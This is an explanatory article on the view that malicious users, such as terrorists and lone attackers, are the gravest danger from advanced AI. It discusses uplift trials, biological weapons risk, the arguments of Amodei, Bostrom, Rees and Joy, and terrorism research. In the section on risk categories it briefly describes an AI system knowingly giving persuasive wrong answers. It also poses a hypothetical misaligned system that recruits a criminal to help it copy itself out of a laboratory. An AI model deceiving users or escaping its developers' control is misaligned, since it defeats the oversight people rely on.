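# Users as the main danger from advanced AI: expert views and evidence on non-state actors and weapons

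## What it means to say that users are the danger

Some people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think its gravest danger comes from the people who use it. They worry less about the companies that build AI models than about terrorists, criminals and aggrieved individuals, who could use a model to gain abilities that once took years of training. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the US Senate a version of this view in July 2023, when he warned that AI could soon "greatly widen the range of actors" capable of a large biological attack. The Washington think tank CNAS quotes the warning in its report *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024).

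The claim matters because it affects which controls people want. Someone who accepts it will want to control who may use a capable model, for what purposes, and under whose supervision. Someone who fears the companies or governments that own the models will want rules for developers, since checks on customers don't restrain the firm that runs them. Someone who fears the systems themselves will want controls on the technology, including on whether engineers should build the next version at all.

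Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI pursue human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want is also useful to someone who wants to do harm. They think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

### Four sources of harm

Harm from AI can come from users who misuse it, from developers or states that abuse it, from a system that acts against its makers' intent, and from accidents. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, draw the lines a little differently. Their paper sets out the safety strategy of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and it names four areas of risk:

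- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker who enlists a model to attack critical infrastructure is their example.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by giving persuasive answers that it "knows" to be wrong. (They use "know" very broadly.)
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing it, as when an AI agent in charge of a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
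- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interplay of many people, organisations and systems, and a change to any single one of them would not have prevented it.

This scheme does not count abuse by developers as misuse. Its definition depends on the developer's intent, so a company that used its own model against the public would not be misusing it, and neither would a government that built a model for repression. A government that attacked with somebody else's model would be misusing it. This boundary is sensible for a company planning its own safety work, but it is a poor one for judging whether users are the *main* danger, because it leaves abuse by developers out of the comparison.

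Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy sorts dangers by timing (before or after release) and by cause (deliberate action, human error, the environment, or the system itself). It separates a developer who deliberately designs a dangerous system, which counts as a danger before release, from a person who uses a finished language model to write fake news for political gain, which counts as one after release. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of published AI risks, builds on this taxonomy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) instead divides the risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Most of the schemes listed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) include a category for malicious people, but their other categories differ.

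Real cases will also fall under more than one heading. Shah and colleagues call their own areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the laboratory. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) examines a more ordinary overlap, in which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a terrorist's attack. The claim that users are the danger is therefore best read as a claim about whose intent drives the harm. It leaves open who could have prevented the harm, and a developer may be badly at fault for an attack it never wanted.

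The view has no settled name. These writers speak of "misuse" or "malicious use", and none uses the term "user-side", so "user-side threat model" is only a descriptive label. It means more than "misuse" because it includes the claim that this kind of harm ranks above the others.

### Which users

The users are mostly non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government. They differ so much in skill, money and aims that an argument about one may not apply to another.

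An organised terrorist group can divide its work among members, usually has some money, and pursues a political or religious aim that may or may not call for mass killing. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that terrorists who attack computer systems may be well funded but have historically had weak technical skills. Such a group has much to gain from easy access to expertise. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in its combat and daily operations.

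A criminal enterprise may have as much money and more skill, but it wants profit. Mass killing is seldom profitable and brings an intense police response, so arguments about fraud, extortion and hacking apply to criminals much better than arguments about weapons of mass destruction do.

The lone attacker acts from ideology, grievance or a wish for notoriety. He has little money and no colleagues, so he is limited to what he can do himself. AI could change this a good deal, since automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people, as Shah and colleagues observe. Relying on fewer people also leaves fewer who might report him. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, opens with a suspected case. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some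 help from AI.

A trained insider, such as a scientist with a grudge, already has the necessary skill and gets access through the job. Few insiders join an organisation with hostile plans already formed, according to *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, so screening people when they are hired will miss many of them. It is hard to judge how much AI adds to an insider's abilities, because experts learn the least from a model but also need the least help.

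The user-side argument applies best to people who want to do harm but lack the skill, though how much skill they lack is often left vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of feared users in twelve AI developers' safety policies. For chemical and biological weapons, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", Anthropic's to people with basic technical backgrounds such as an undergraduate science degree, and Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors". The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any such user. A test that clears a model for one of these users may provide little evidence about its safety with another.

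Zhang's remedy is to profile each imagined attacker on six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money (from under $1,000 to over $10 million) and time (from under a day to over six months). Separating AI skill from subject knowledge is useful because a person may have one without the other. The list omits attackers' aims, though, which distinguish criminals from terrorists. Skill also affects how well controls work. Rescorla (2026), in a draft on AI and security policy, judges it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. If he is right, access controls work best against unsophisticated users, who are central to the argument that users are the main danger.

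### Uplift

The dispute is about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with other available resources, such as a search engine. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it, so researchers run randomised controlled trials. They randomly assign people to a group with AI or a group without it, then compare the groups' results.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists with experience of such trials. The paper calls "uplift" a misnomer, because some trials find that AI does not improve performance at all. Organisations also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful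 tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, with no human in the comparison.

An uplift figure therefore means little unless readers know what the model was compared with. A novice using a new chatbot may do far better than one using only a library, but no better than one using last year's chatbot. Developers often care about "marginal risk", the risk that a new model adds to what people can already get, but without a shared baseline each of them is, in Zhang's phrase, "measuring a delta against a different zero". Comparing a model with no AI at all overstates how much that model adds, while a developer that compares each model only with the previous one may find a small increase every time and miss how much those increases add up to.

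Even with a fixed baseline, the same result can look large or small. Suppose 2% of novices (people with little or no training in the field) succeed at a difficult task with a search engine, and 4% succeed with an AI model. The increase can be described as a doubling of the success rate or as a rise of two percentage points.

- As a ratio, uplift is 4% ÷ 2% = 2. AI has doubled the success rate.
- As a difference, uplift is 4% − 2% = 2 percentage points. Of every 100 people with AI, 96 still fail.

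If AI raises the success rate from 2% to 4%, the risk from each attempt doubles, but how much that matters depends partly on how many people try. With 50 attempts, expected successes rise from 1 to 2; with 10,000, they rise from 200 to 400. Judging whether the risk was already worth worrying about also requires the starting rate, not just the ratio. A trial holds the number of attempts fixed, so it would miss any increase in how many people try. If AI made the task look feasible and 20,000 people tried it instead of 10,000, expected successes would rise from 200 to 800, but the trial would show only that the success rate had doubled.

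Small effects on rare successes are also hard to detect. The 16 studies discussed in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had a median of 110 participants. An even split would put 55 people in each group, so the invented case would produce about one success without AI and two with it. Chance could easily produce or reverse that gap, so a finding of "no significant difference" in a trial of this size does not rule out a doubling. This is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report effects in their original units, with the margin of error, alongside any standardised figure.

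### Knowing, sharing and acting

People who say that a model "can help someone build a weapon" often conflate three questions: whether the model has the relevant knowledge, whether it will provide that knowledge, and whether the recipient can act on it.

Testers usually measure what a model knows by having it answer a set of questions on its own. One such set, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about the practical knowledge needed for laboratory work. A high score is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the testers may have failed to draw it out. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

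Whether users can get dangerous information from a model depends on its safeguards: trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. A company can maintain these while the model runs on its own servers, but it loses that control when it releases an open-weight model, a file that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter and that nobody can recall. Shah and colleagues therefore distinguish two arguments for safety. A developer can argue that its model lacks the capability to cause severe harm, or it can concede the capability and argue that its safeguards have proved strong enough when people tried to break them. Evidence for the second argument does not apply to a copy without the safeguards.

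Acting on an answer takes materials, money, patience and often tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to pass on in writing. Zhang draws on Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, who places "sub-experts" between novices and experts, meaning people with advanced theory but no practical experience of weapons development. A model that supplies theory might bring a novice to roughly the level of a sub-expert but no further. Trials with human participants come closest to testing whether users can act on an answer, although trials on paper leave out laboratory work. Help reaches an attacker only if the answer to all three questions is yes, so a model can score well in exams and its user's experiment can still fail.

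### Why biology dominates the debate

Developers' policies commonly group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, but biological weapons get most of the attention. Shah and colleagues rank them above the others because attack seems much easier than defence, contagion can spread the harm, and the barrier to entry is relatively low. Contagion is probably the most important of these reasons. With most weapons, the damage grows roughly with the resources the attacker puts in, so a person with few resources can do only limited harm. An infectious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, so even a small group with few resources could in theory cause a catastrophe.

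The history also fits the user-side argument. States have had the skill to make biological weapons but have found them unwieldy and imprecise, and CNAS judged in 2024 that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term. Non-state actors have repeatedly tried, with limited success, because the work is inherently complex. If a lack of expertise has held them back, AI that supplies it matters more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, where the scarce ingredient is fissile material. Much of biology is also dual-use, serving medicine as well as harm, so governments cannot simply restrict access to the knowledge.

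Each step is open to challenge. CNAS describes less worried experts who reply that making, storing and spreading such a weapon is far harder than most people realise, and that decades of warnings have passed without a major attack. Shah and colleagues themselves acknowledge significant uncertainty about how much biological risk AI adds. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, argues that engineered plagues and nuclear bombs have drawn attention away from simpler attacks that terrorists are more likely to attempt. Someone could accept that argument and still put biology first, because one successful biological attack might kill more people than all the simpler attacks together.

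## The case that individuals and small groups become the main danger

People who rank users as the greatest danger from AI think that individuals have not killed on the scale of armies mainly because they lack the skill. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some people want to kill a great many others.
2. Few people have the skill to do it.
3. The wish and the skill have rarely met in one person.
4. AI can supply the skill.
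5. The number of people who have both therefore grows, and sooner or later one of them succeeds.

The main current statement of this case is Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on his website in January 2026, which also covers several other dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In the part on this danger, Amodei assumes that engineers have already solved the problem of AI systems turning against people, so the systems do what their customers want, and that anyone can rent one that performs like a genius. He expects this to bring enormous benefits, but he also expects a few customers to want help with mass murder.

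### Motive and ability

Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. Amodei writes that a "disturbed loner" can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. As long as only a few highly trained people have the ability, the risk from any one person stays fairly low.

Amodei goes further and suggests that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers at great risk to themselves. Amodei's exceptions are Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and serial bomber who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who "seems to have orchestrated" the American anthrax attacks of 2001; and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which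 killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks that even they lacked the ability to, though this is less obvious for Ivins, given his field, than for the others.

People with the skill to cause great destruction, such as virologists, tend not to want to kill. AI would break that correlation by giving a virologist's capability to a loner who wants to kill but lacks discipline and skill. Amodei thinks this holds wherever great destruction is possible but takes a lot of skill, and biology worries him most. He also expects AI-led cyberattacks to become a serious threat, but thinks they are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

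Amodei acknowledges that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which is awkward for this account. He answers that if an attack takes high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, even if most people with the same wish don't. People with little ability commit attacks that require little, such as school shootings. This is a fair reply about difficult attacks, but most terrorism uses guns and simple bombs, where skill should matter less to who succeeds. If terrorists are still well educated, the negative correlation between ability and the wish to kill may hold for lone killers but not for members of organised groups.

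Amodei specifically fears that a model could guide a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months, helping him whenever something failed, much as technical support helps a customer who knows nothing about computers. A textbook or a leaked document gives every reader the same text, so he can't use it to find out what he did wrong. If this kind of help is the real danger, then getting a single dangerous fact out of a model is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

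### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose that 1,000 people a year seriously want to commit mass murder with a weapon of mass destruction, and that 1 person in 10,000 is able to.

- Capable attackers per year = willing people per year × the share of them who are able.
- Without AI: 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade.
- With AI that makes 1 person in 100 able: 1,000 × 1/100 = 10 a year.

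Nobody in the example has become more violent. The hundredfold rise comes entirely from skill.

If such people turn up at random, at an average of one a decade, there is a 37% chance that a given decade has none, so a decade without one is weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. At an average of ten a year, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000.

Both inputs matter equally. If there were 100 willing people instead of 1,000, there would be one capable attacker a century without AI and one a year with it, while 10,000 would mean one a year without AI and 100 a year with it. Amodei doesn't estimate how many malicious people there are, and says only that there is "potentially a large number".

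The calculation also assumes that motive and ability are independent, because it applies the share of able people in the whole population to the willing ones. Suppose instead that willing people are ten times less likely than others to be able, as Amodei suspects, or ten times more likely. Suppose too that AI then gives everyone a 1 in 100 chance of being able.

| How motive and ability are related | Able among the willing, without AI | Capable attackers a year, without AI | Capable attackers a year, with AI | Increase |
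|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 times |
| Willing people are less often able | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 times |
| Willing people are more often able | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |

A negative correlation therefore means that the past was safer and that AI has a larger effect. This is why Amodei can think that the world has been fairly safe from such people but may soon not be. But the table assumes that AI removes the correlation completely. If willing people lack patience or discipline as well as knowledge, they may also be worse at using AI. If they were still ten times less likely than others to be capable, the row for the negative correlation would show 1 capable attacker a year with AI instead of 10, and a 100-fold increase instead of a 1,000-fold one.

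The hundredfold rise is far larger than anything Amodei says his company has measured. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. In the example, a tripling would mean three capable attackers a decade. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, but the strongest version of the argument is still mostly a forecast of what they will be able to do.

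### Joy, Rees and Bostrom

Amodei took the title of this part of his essay, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a magazine article he had read 25 years earlier. In it, Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared twentieth-century weapons with three technologies he expected in the twenty-first century: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale). He wrote that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and secret information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

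Joy feared self-replication most, because a bomb explodes once but an organism or a tiny robot can copy itself. He also noted that the harm a violent person can do depends on their particular skills. He recalled a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by his family's murder, releases a plague, and remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. Kaczynski was brilliant and strongly motivated, but he lacked the specific ability to kill thousands, and his bombs killed three people in 17 years.

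Some of Joy's forecasts were poor. He thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not happen. He also assumed too readily that people with access to knowledge could use it. Scientists had published much of the relevant biology, but not every reader could apply it. An AI model that can explain, correct and adapt might help an untrained person use published knowledge, and it might teach a mathematician the biology he never studied. Joy wrote about intelligent machines too, but mainly as possible successors to humanity.

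The British astronomer Martin Rees made the case in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. The Spectator's review (2003) reported his view that the coming threats might become greater than the nuclear threat, and might come mainly from individuals or small groups with advanced technology rather than from governments or even "rogue states". Rees did not think humanity would wipe itself out, but he thought it would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks.

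Rees said in a 2006 lecture that "in a global village there will be global village idiots" and that "just one could be too many", according to Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006). He had in mind religious fanatics, but also people with the mentality of an arsonist or a designer of computer viruses. Including them widens the group of people who might be willing to cause mass harm, because an arsonist doesn't need an ideological motive. In 2006, an arsonist who wanted to start a plague still had to learn biology, and AI might spare him most of that learning. Rees has since told The Sunday Times that AI is among the technologies that will "empower small groups or individuals to have an effect globally".

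The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made the most general version of this case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck.

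Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had instead allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a few common objects. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, and others would have made the same discovery without him. Governments could not have removed such common materials. Bostrom expects that "nihilists, extortionists, revanchists" and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In the version he calls optimistic, governments regain control through constant surveillance, police raids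 and execution on the spot.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

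- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom's reason for expecting an attack is close to the worked example. If any randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting to carry one out, a large enough population will contain people who do. He also considers the severity of each attack, which the example left out. If five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear device in a year, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a biological agent able to kill billions with the same effort, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A more destructive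 weapon can therefore threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, a black ball is a discovery that makes destruction easy for everyone. AI could have that effect without creating a new weapon if it made an old, difficult technique easy. A technology that seemed less dangerous because misusing it took years of training could then become a black ball long after its invention. Unlike the objects in the thought experiment, AI can be provided by a company that refuses to help dangerous users, at least until the company releases the model's weights.

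Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied to him in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson noted that many people in technology say small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking, but said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also warned against basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases. His demand for data is reasonable and applies to Joy and Rees as well. It is less decisive against a claim about AI, because a long series of past attacks would provide little evidence about a tool that most attackers have never had.

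Even people who accept the rest of the argument should worry about the remedy. Bostrom thinks that a general ability to handle black balls of this kind would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state", and Rees foresees a tension between security and liberty. For people who fear governments more than lone attackers, a defence strong enough to stop those attackers could become the larger danger.

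### Why deterrence restrains states and fails here

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the threat of retaliation is a common explanation. A government has cities, a population and leaders who want to stay alive and in power. A rival can threaten all of these, and it usually knows which government to threaten.

Bostrom treats danger from powerful actors as a separate type of vulnerability, in which ordinary self-interest pushes governments towards disaster, for example because whoever strikes first wins. Changing the incentives can help. During the Cold War, submarines that would survive a first strike made striking first much less attractive. Individuals are different because hardly any of them would gain from releasing a plague, and ordinary incentives don't move the few who would do it anyway. Prison does not deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and he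 has no cities that others could threaten in retaliation.

The risk of an attack grows with the number of actors able to carry one out. Bostrom notes that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, it would not be very alarming for a handful of actors to have that ability. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. If 100 million people had an equally destructive power and the same fraction would use it, the expected number of attackers would be 100.

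Deterrence would still have some effect on users. Criminals who want money also want to stay out of prison, and a terrorist organisation may have territory or supporters to lose. If fear of punishment deterred nine in ten of the 1,000 willing people in the worked example, the number of capable attackers a year with AI would fall from ten to one, which is still ten times the rate without AI.

The same contrast explains why Amodei, though alarmed about loners, does not rank them first. He writes that people should also worry, and "likely substantially more so", about the use of AI to seize power, probably by larger and more established actors. Seizing power takes enough strength to overcome everyone else, so the main risk comes from the strongest actors. Destruction takes much less strength where attack is easier than defence, and the main risk then comes from the most numerous actors, who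 are likely to be small. Amodei's essay is the fullest current case for fearing users, but he puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of those who might use AI to seize power.

### Amodei's replies to sceptics

When Anthropic began warning about biological risk in 2023, sceptics said that everything a model could tell a user was already on Google. Amodei replies that this was never true, because Google lacked certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how, and that by the end of 2023 models clearly offered more than Google on some steps. In his account, sceptics then said that models gave theoretical information but could not help anyone acquire a weapon from start to finish. He responds by citing the doubling or tripling in Anthropic's tests, which led the company to release Claude Opus 4 and several later models under stricter protections.

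By January 2026 he believed that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process. This claim is much narrower than his line about "essentially making everyone a PhD virologist". It covers millions of graduates, but not the disturbed loner who never finished school. Even the narrower claim depends on how far advice can replace practical skill.

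Some sceptics say that society can block such weapons without restricting AI, for instance by making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Amodei supports compulsory screening as a complement to safeguards on AI models, and points out that US federal law does not require it. In the worked example, screening lowers the share of willing people who are able to make such a weapon, whatever they have learned from a chatbot.

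Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard from anyone else, is that bad actors may not want to use what AI offers them. Most lone killers are disturbed and unpredictable. A biological attack might infect the attacker, makes it hard to target particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months of patience, which most disturbed people lack. Methods of murder also go in and out of fashion. Amodei observes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings in the 1990s and 2000s, and he attributes the change to imitation because no new technology explains it.

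He calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives can change for no reason, one attack would be enough, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers are willing to spend a long time on a plot. Bostrom expects that one successful attack of this kind would put the idea on everyone's mind and lead more people to try it.

The example of the hijackers slightly weakens Amodei's case, however. His argument rested on unskilled loners, but he answers an objection about loners by citing patient, organised people, who have always been better placed to acquire skills or recruit someone who has them. AI would newly empower people who have the patience for months of work but lack the training. If 1 in 20 of the ten newly capable attackers a year fits that description, there would be one every two years, still five times the original rate but far below ten a year. Amodei himself thinks an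 attack probably would not come as soon as one became widely possible, but he considers the risk serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

### The warnings of 2026 and the charge of self-interest

Other heads of AI companies gave similar warnings in 2026, most of them alongside other fears. In a February interview carried by MyJoyOnline, around the time of an AI summit in India, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis named two main threats, the use of the technology by "bad actors" and the loss of control over systems as they grow more powerful. Asked whether he could slow the technology down to give experts more time, he said his company was "only one player in the ecosystem". Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* describes the first threat as bad actors turning beneficial technologies to harmful ends.

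In April, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Allen and VandeHei (2026), in *Axios AM*, that cyberattacks and biological attacks were the two most immediate threats. He said the idea of terrorist groups using models to create new pathogens was "no longer a theoretical thing", or soon wouldn't be. In the recording, Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, he explains that he thinks companies can limit misuse with training and filters as long as the strongest models belong to "pretty responsible companies". He worried that very capable open models would soon be good at biology.

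In June, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta signed an open letter that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a July column, mentions the letter. Its columnists ask almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and nearly all name a killer pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. This is the closest thing to agreement that users, or at least one kind of attack by users, are the main danger. The columnists add that such a pathogen "isn't a likely scenario".

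In September, Altman described two ways in which AI progress "could go very badly", neither of them misuse by ordinary customers: humans could lose control of AI, or AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). This is compatible with his earlier statement, since the most immediate threat need not be the worst one, but it makes him a weak source for the view that users are the gravest danger. In October he argued that the world should accept some risk from misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*).

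Critics reply that company leaders gain from such talk. Allen and VandeHei themselves write that Altman has "every reason to hype the technology" to raise money at higher valuations, and they call the policy paper he was promoting in April "a play to shape regulation before regulation shapes them". The New Republic read the same paper as a sales pitch to Democrats before the midterm elections. According to a Fortune headline (2026), other critics called it a cover for "regulatory nihilism". One critic in that article, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine a California AI safety law while legislators were still debating it.

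A company's warning that its model could help someone start a pandemic also advertises how powerful the model is. It shifts attention from the company to its customers and to rivals who publish their models openly. But companies also have reasons to play down this risk. Talk of bioweapons invites regulation, and Amodei says the filters Anthropic runs against them come close to 5% of the cost of serving some of its models. And Altman's September warning did name companies among those who might abuse AI.

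The charge is also weak against the reasoning about motive and ability, which anyone can check and which Rees and Bostrom set out years ago, when neither was selling AI models. It is stronger against claims that outsiders can't check, such as the doubling or tripling that Amodei reports, since Anthropic made the measurements and also sells the models.

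## The case from terrorism research: more efficient attacks with ordinary weapons

Terrorism specialists tend to start from what attackers have done. Most terrorists kill with guns, bombs, knives and vehicles. The few groups that tried to build weapons of mass destruction achieved little, even with money and scientists. Some specialists therefore think that people overstate how much AI will help terrorists. Others think the danger is real but expect it to come mainly from ordinary attacks. They say AI companies and their funders neglect these attacks and focus on the threat from CBRN weapons.

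### What AI offers a terrorist

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, argued in May 2026 that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming terrorism. They start from the "affordance", the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment allows an animal to do. A tree can give an animal food, a lookout or a way to escape a predator. What a tool affords depends on both the tool and its user. Manufacturers build trucks to carry goods, but terrorists discovered that they could also use them to kill people in crowds. Users can also misjudge what a tool offers, for example when a chatbot gives a wrong answer that sounds confident.

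Terrorists don't adopt every tool that might be useful to them. Glazzard and his colleagues took two existing lists of the qualities that attract terrorists to a technology, such as being cheap, simple and reliable, and sorted the 19 items into three tests:

- **Capability:** what the tool can do, and what terrorists believe it can do.
- **Availability:** how easily terrorists can get it and use it.
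- **Effect:** what they achieve with it, both physically and in the minds of the people they want to frighten or recruit.

AI does best on availability, because chatbots are free or cheap and anyone with internet access can use one. But only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique had internet access in 2025, and both countries face severe terrorist threats.

The three researchers find that AI has clearly made terrorists more capable in two activities, producing propaganda and researching targets. They describe these as gains in efficiency, since terrorists have been able to study targets from a laptop for years. They find many scenarios in which AI helps someone invent a new kind of attack or make a chemical or biological weapon, but little evidence that this has happened. They think making such weapons still takes a great deal of skill.

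AI helps terrorist groups least in making their propaganda more effective. More propaganda doesn't necessarily bring more recruits, because people resist persuasion and everyone else is producing more content too. A jihadist group may also lose authority with followers who value religious scholarship if they learn that AI wrote its sermons.

The verdict is convincing for propaganda but less so for mass killing. Someone who wants to start an epidemic doesn't need to persuade anybody, so most of the test of effect doesn't apply, and AI already passes the test of availability. The remaining test is capability, and its result is the most likely to change as models improve. Evidence about use can also change quickly. The three cited a colleague's observation that jihadists did not seem to be using generative AI, since they had no need for it. In Juelich's study, published two months later, former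 members of Boko Haram described using it to plan attacks.

Their broader historical point, that terrorists adopt new ways of communicating much faster than new ways of killing, is more durable. Terrorists were quick to use newspapers, television and social media because terrorism is a way of getting attention. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack the United States with "a few key strokes on the computer", but nobody has yet been able to attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation with confidence. Meanwhile, terrorists turned to knives and vehicles, and broadcast some of their attacks live.

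### Adopters rather than pioneers

The political scientist Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. They explain that terrorist groups are conservative about weapons because a new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses them, and every test gives the police another chance to find the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, largely because they work.

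Byman and Subrahmanian nevertheless call terrorists "capable adopters" of technology that other people have developed. The 9/11 attackers combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack. Islamic State used ordinary social media better than most governments did. In 2023 the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. Byman and Subrahmanian expect terrorists to adopt AI in the same way, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". AI will probably make less able attackers modestly more competent. Many attacks fail because the attacker panics, lacks experience or organises things badly, and advice from a chatbot won't fix all of these problems. But even a modest improvement matters where a group already attacks often.

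Some terrorism researchers doubt that many terrorists want to cause a plague. Most groups kill for political effect, and even Islamic State has supporters whom an epidemic might kill. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni asks why a disturbed loner wouldn't simply buy a rifle and shoot people in a shopping centre, and challenges readers to name one existing terrorist group that wants an AI-designed pathogen.

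This objection concerns the number of willing attackers, which Amodei does not estimate. Byman and Subrahmanian make an exception for nihilists and apocalyptic cults, who have no supporters to lose. The FBI now has a category of "nihilistic violent extremists", people who hate society at large and want it to collapse. Amodei worries about much the same people. The disagreement is over how many there are and how much AI can help them.

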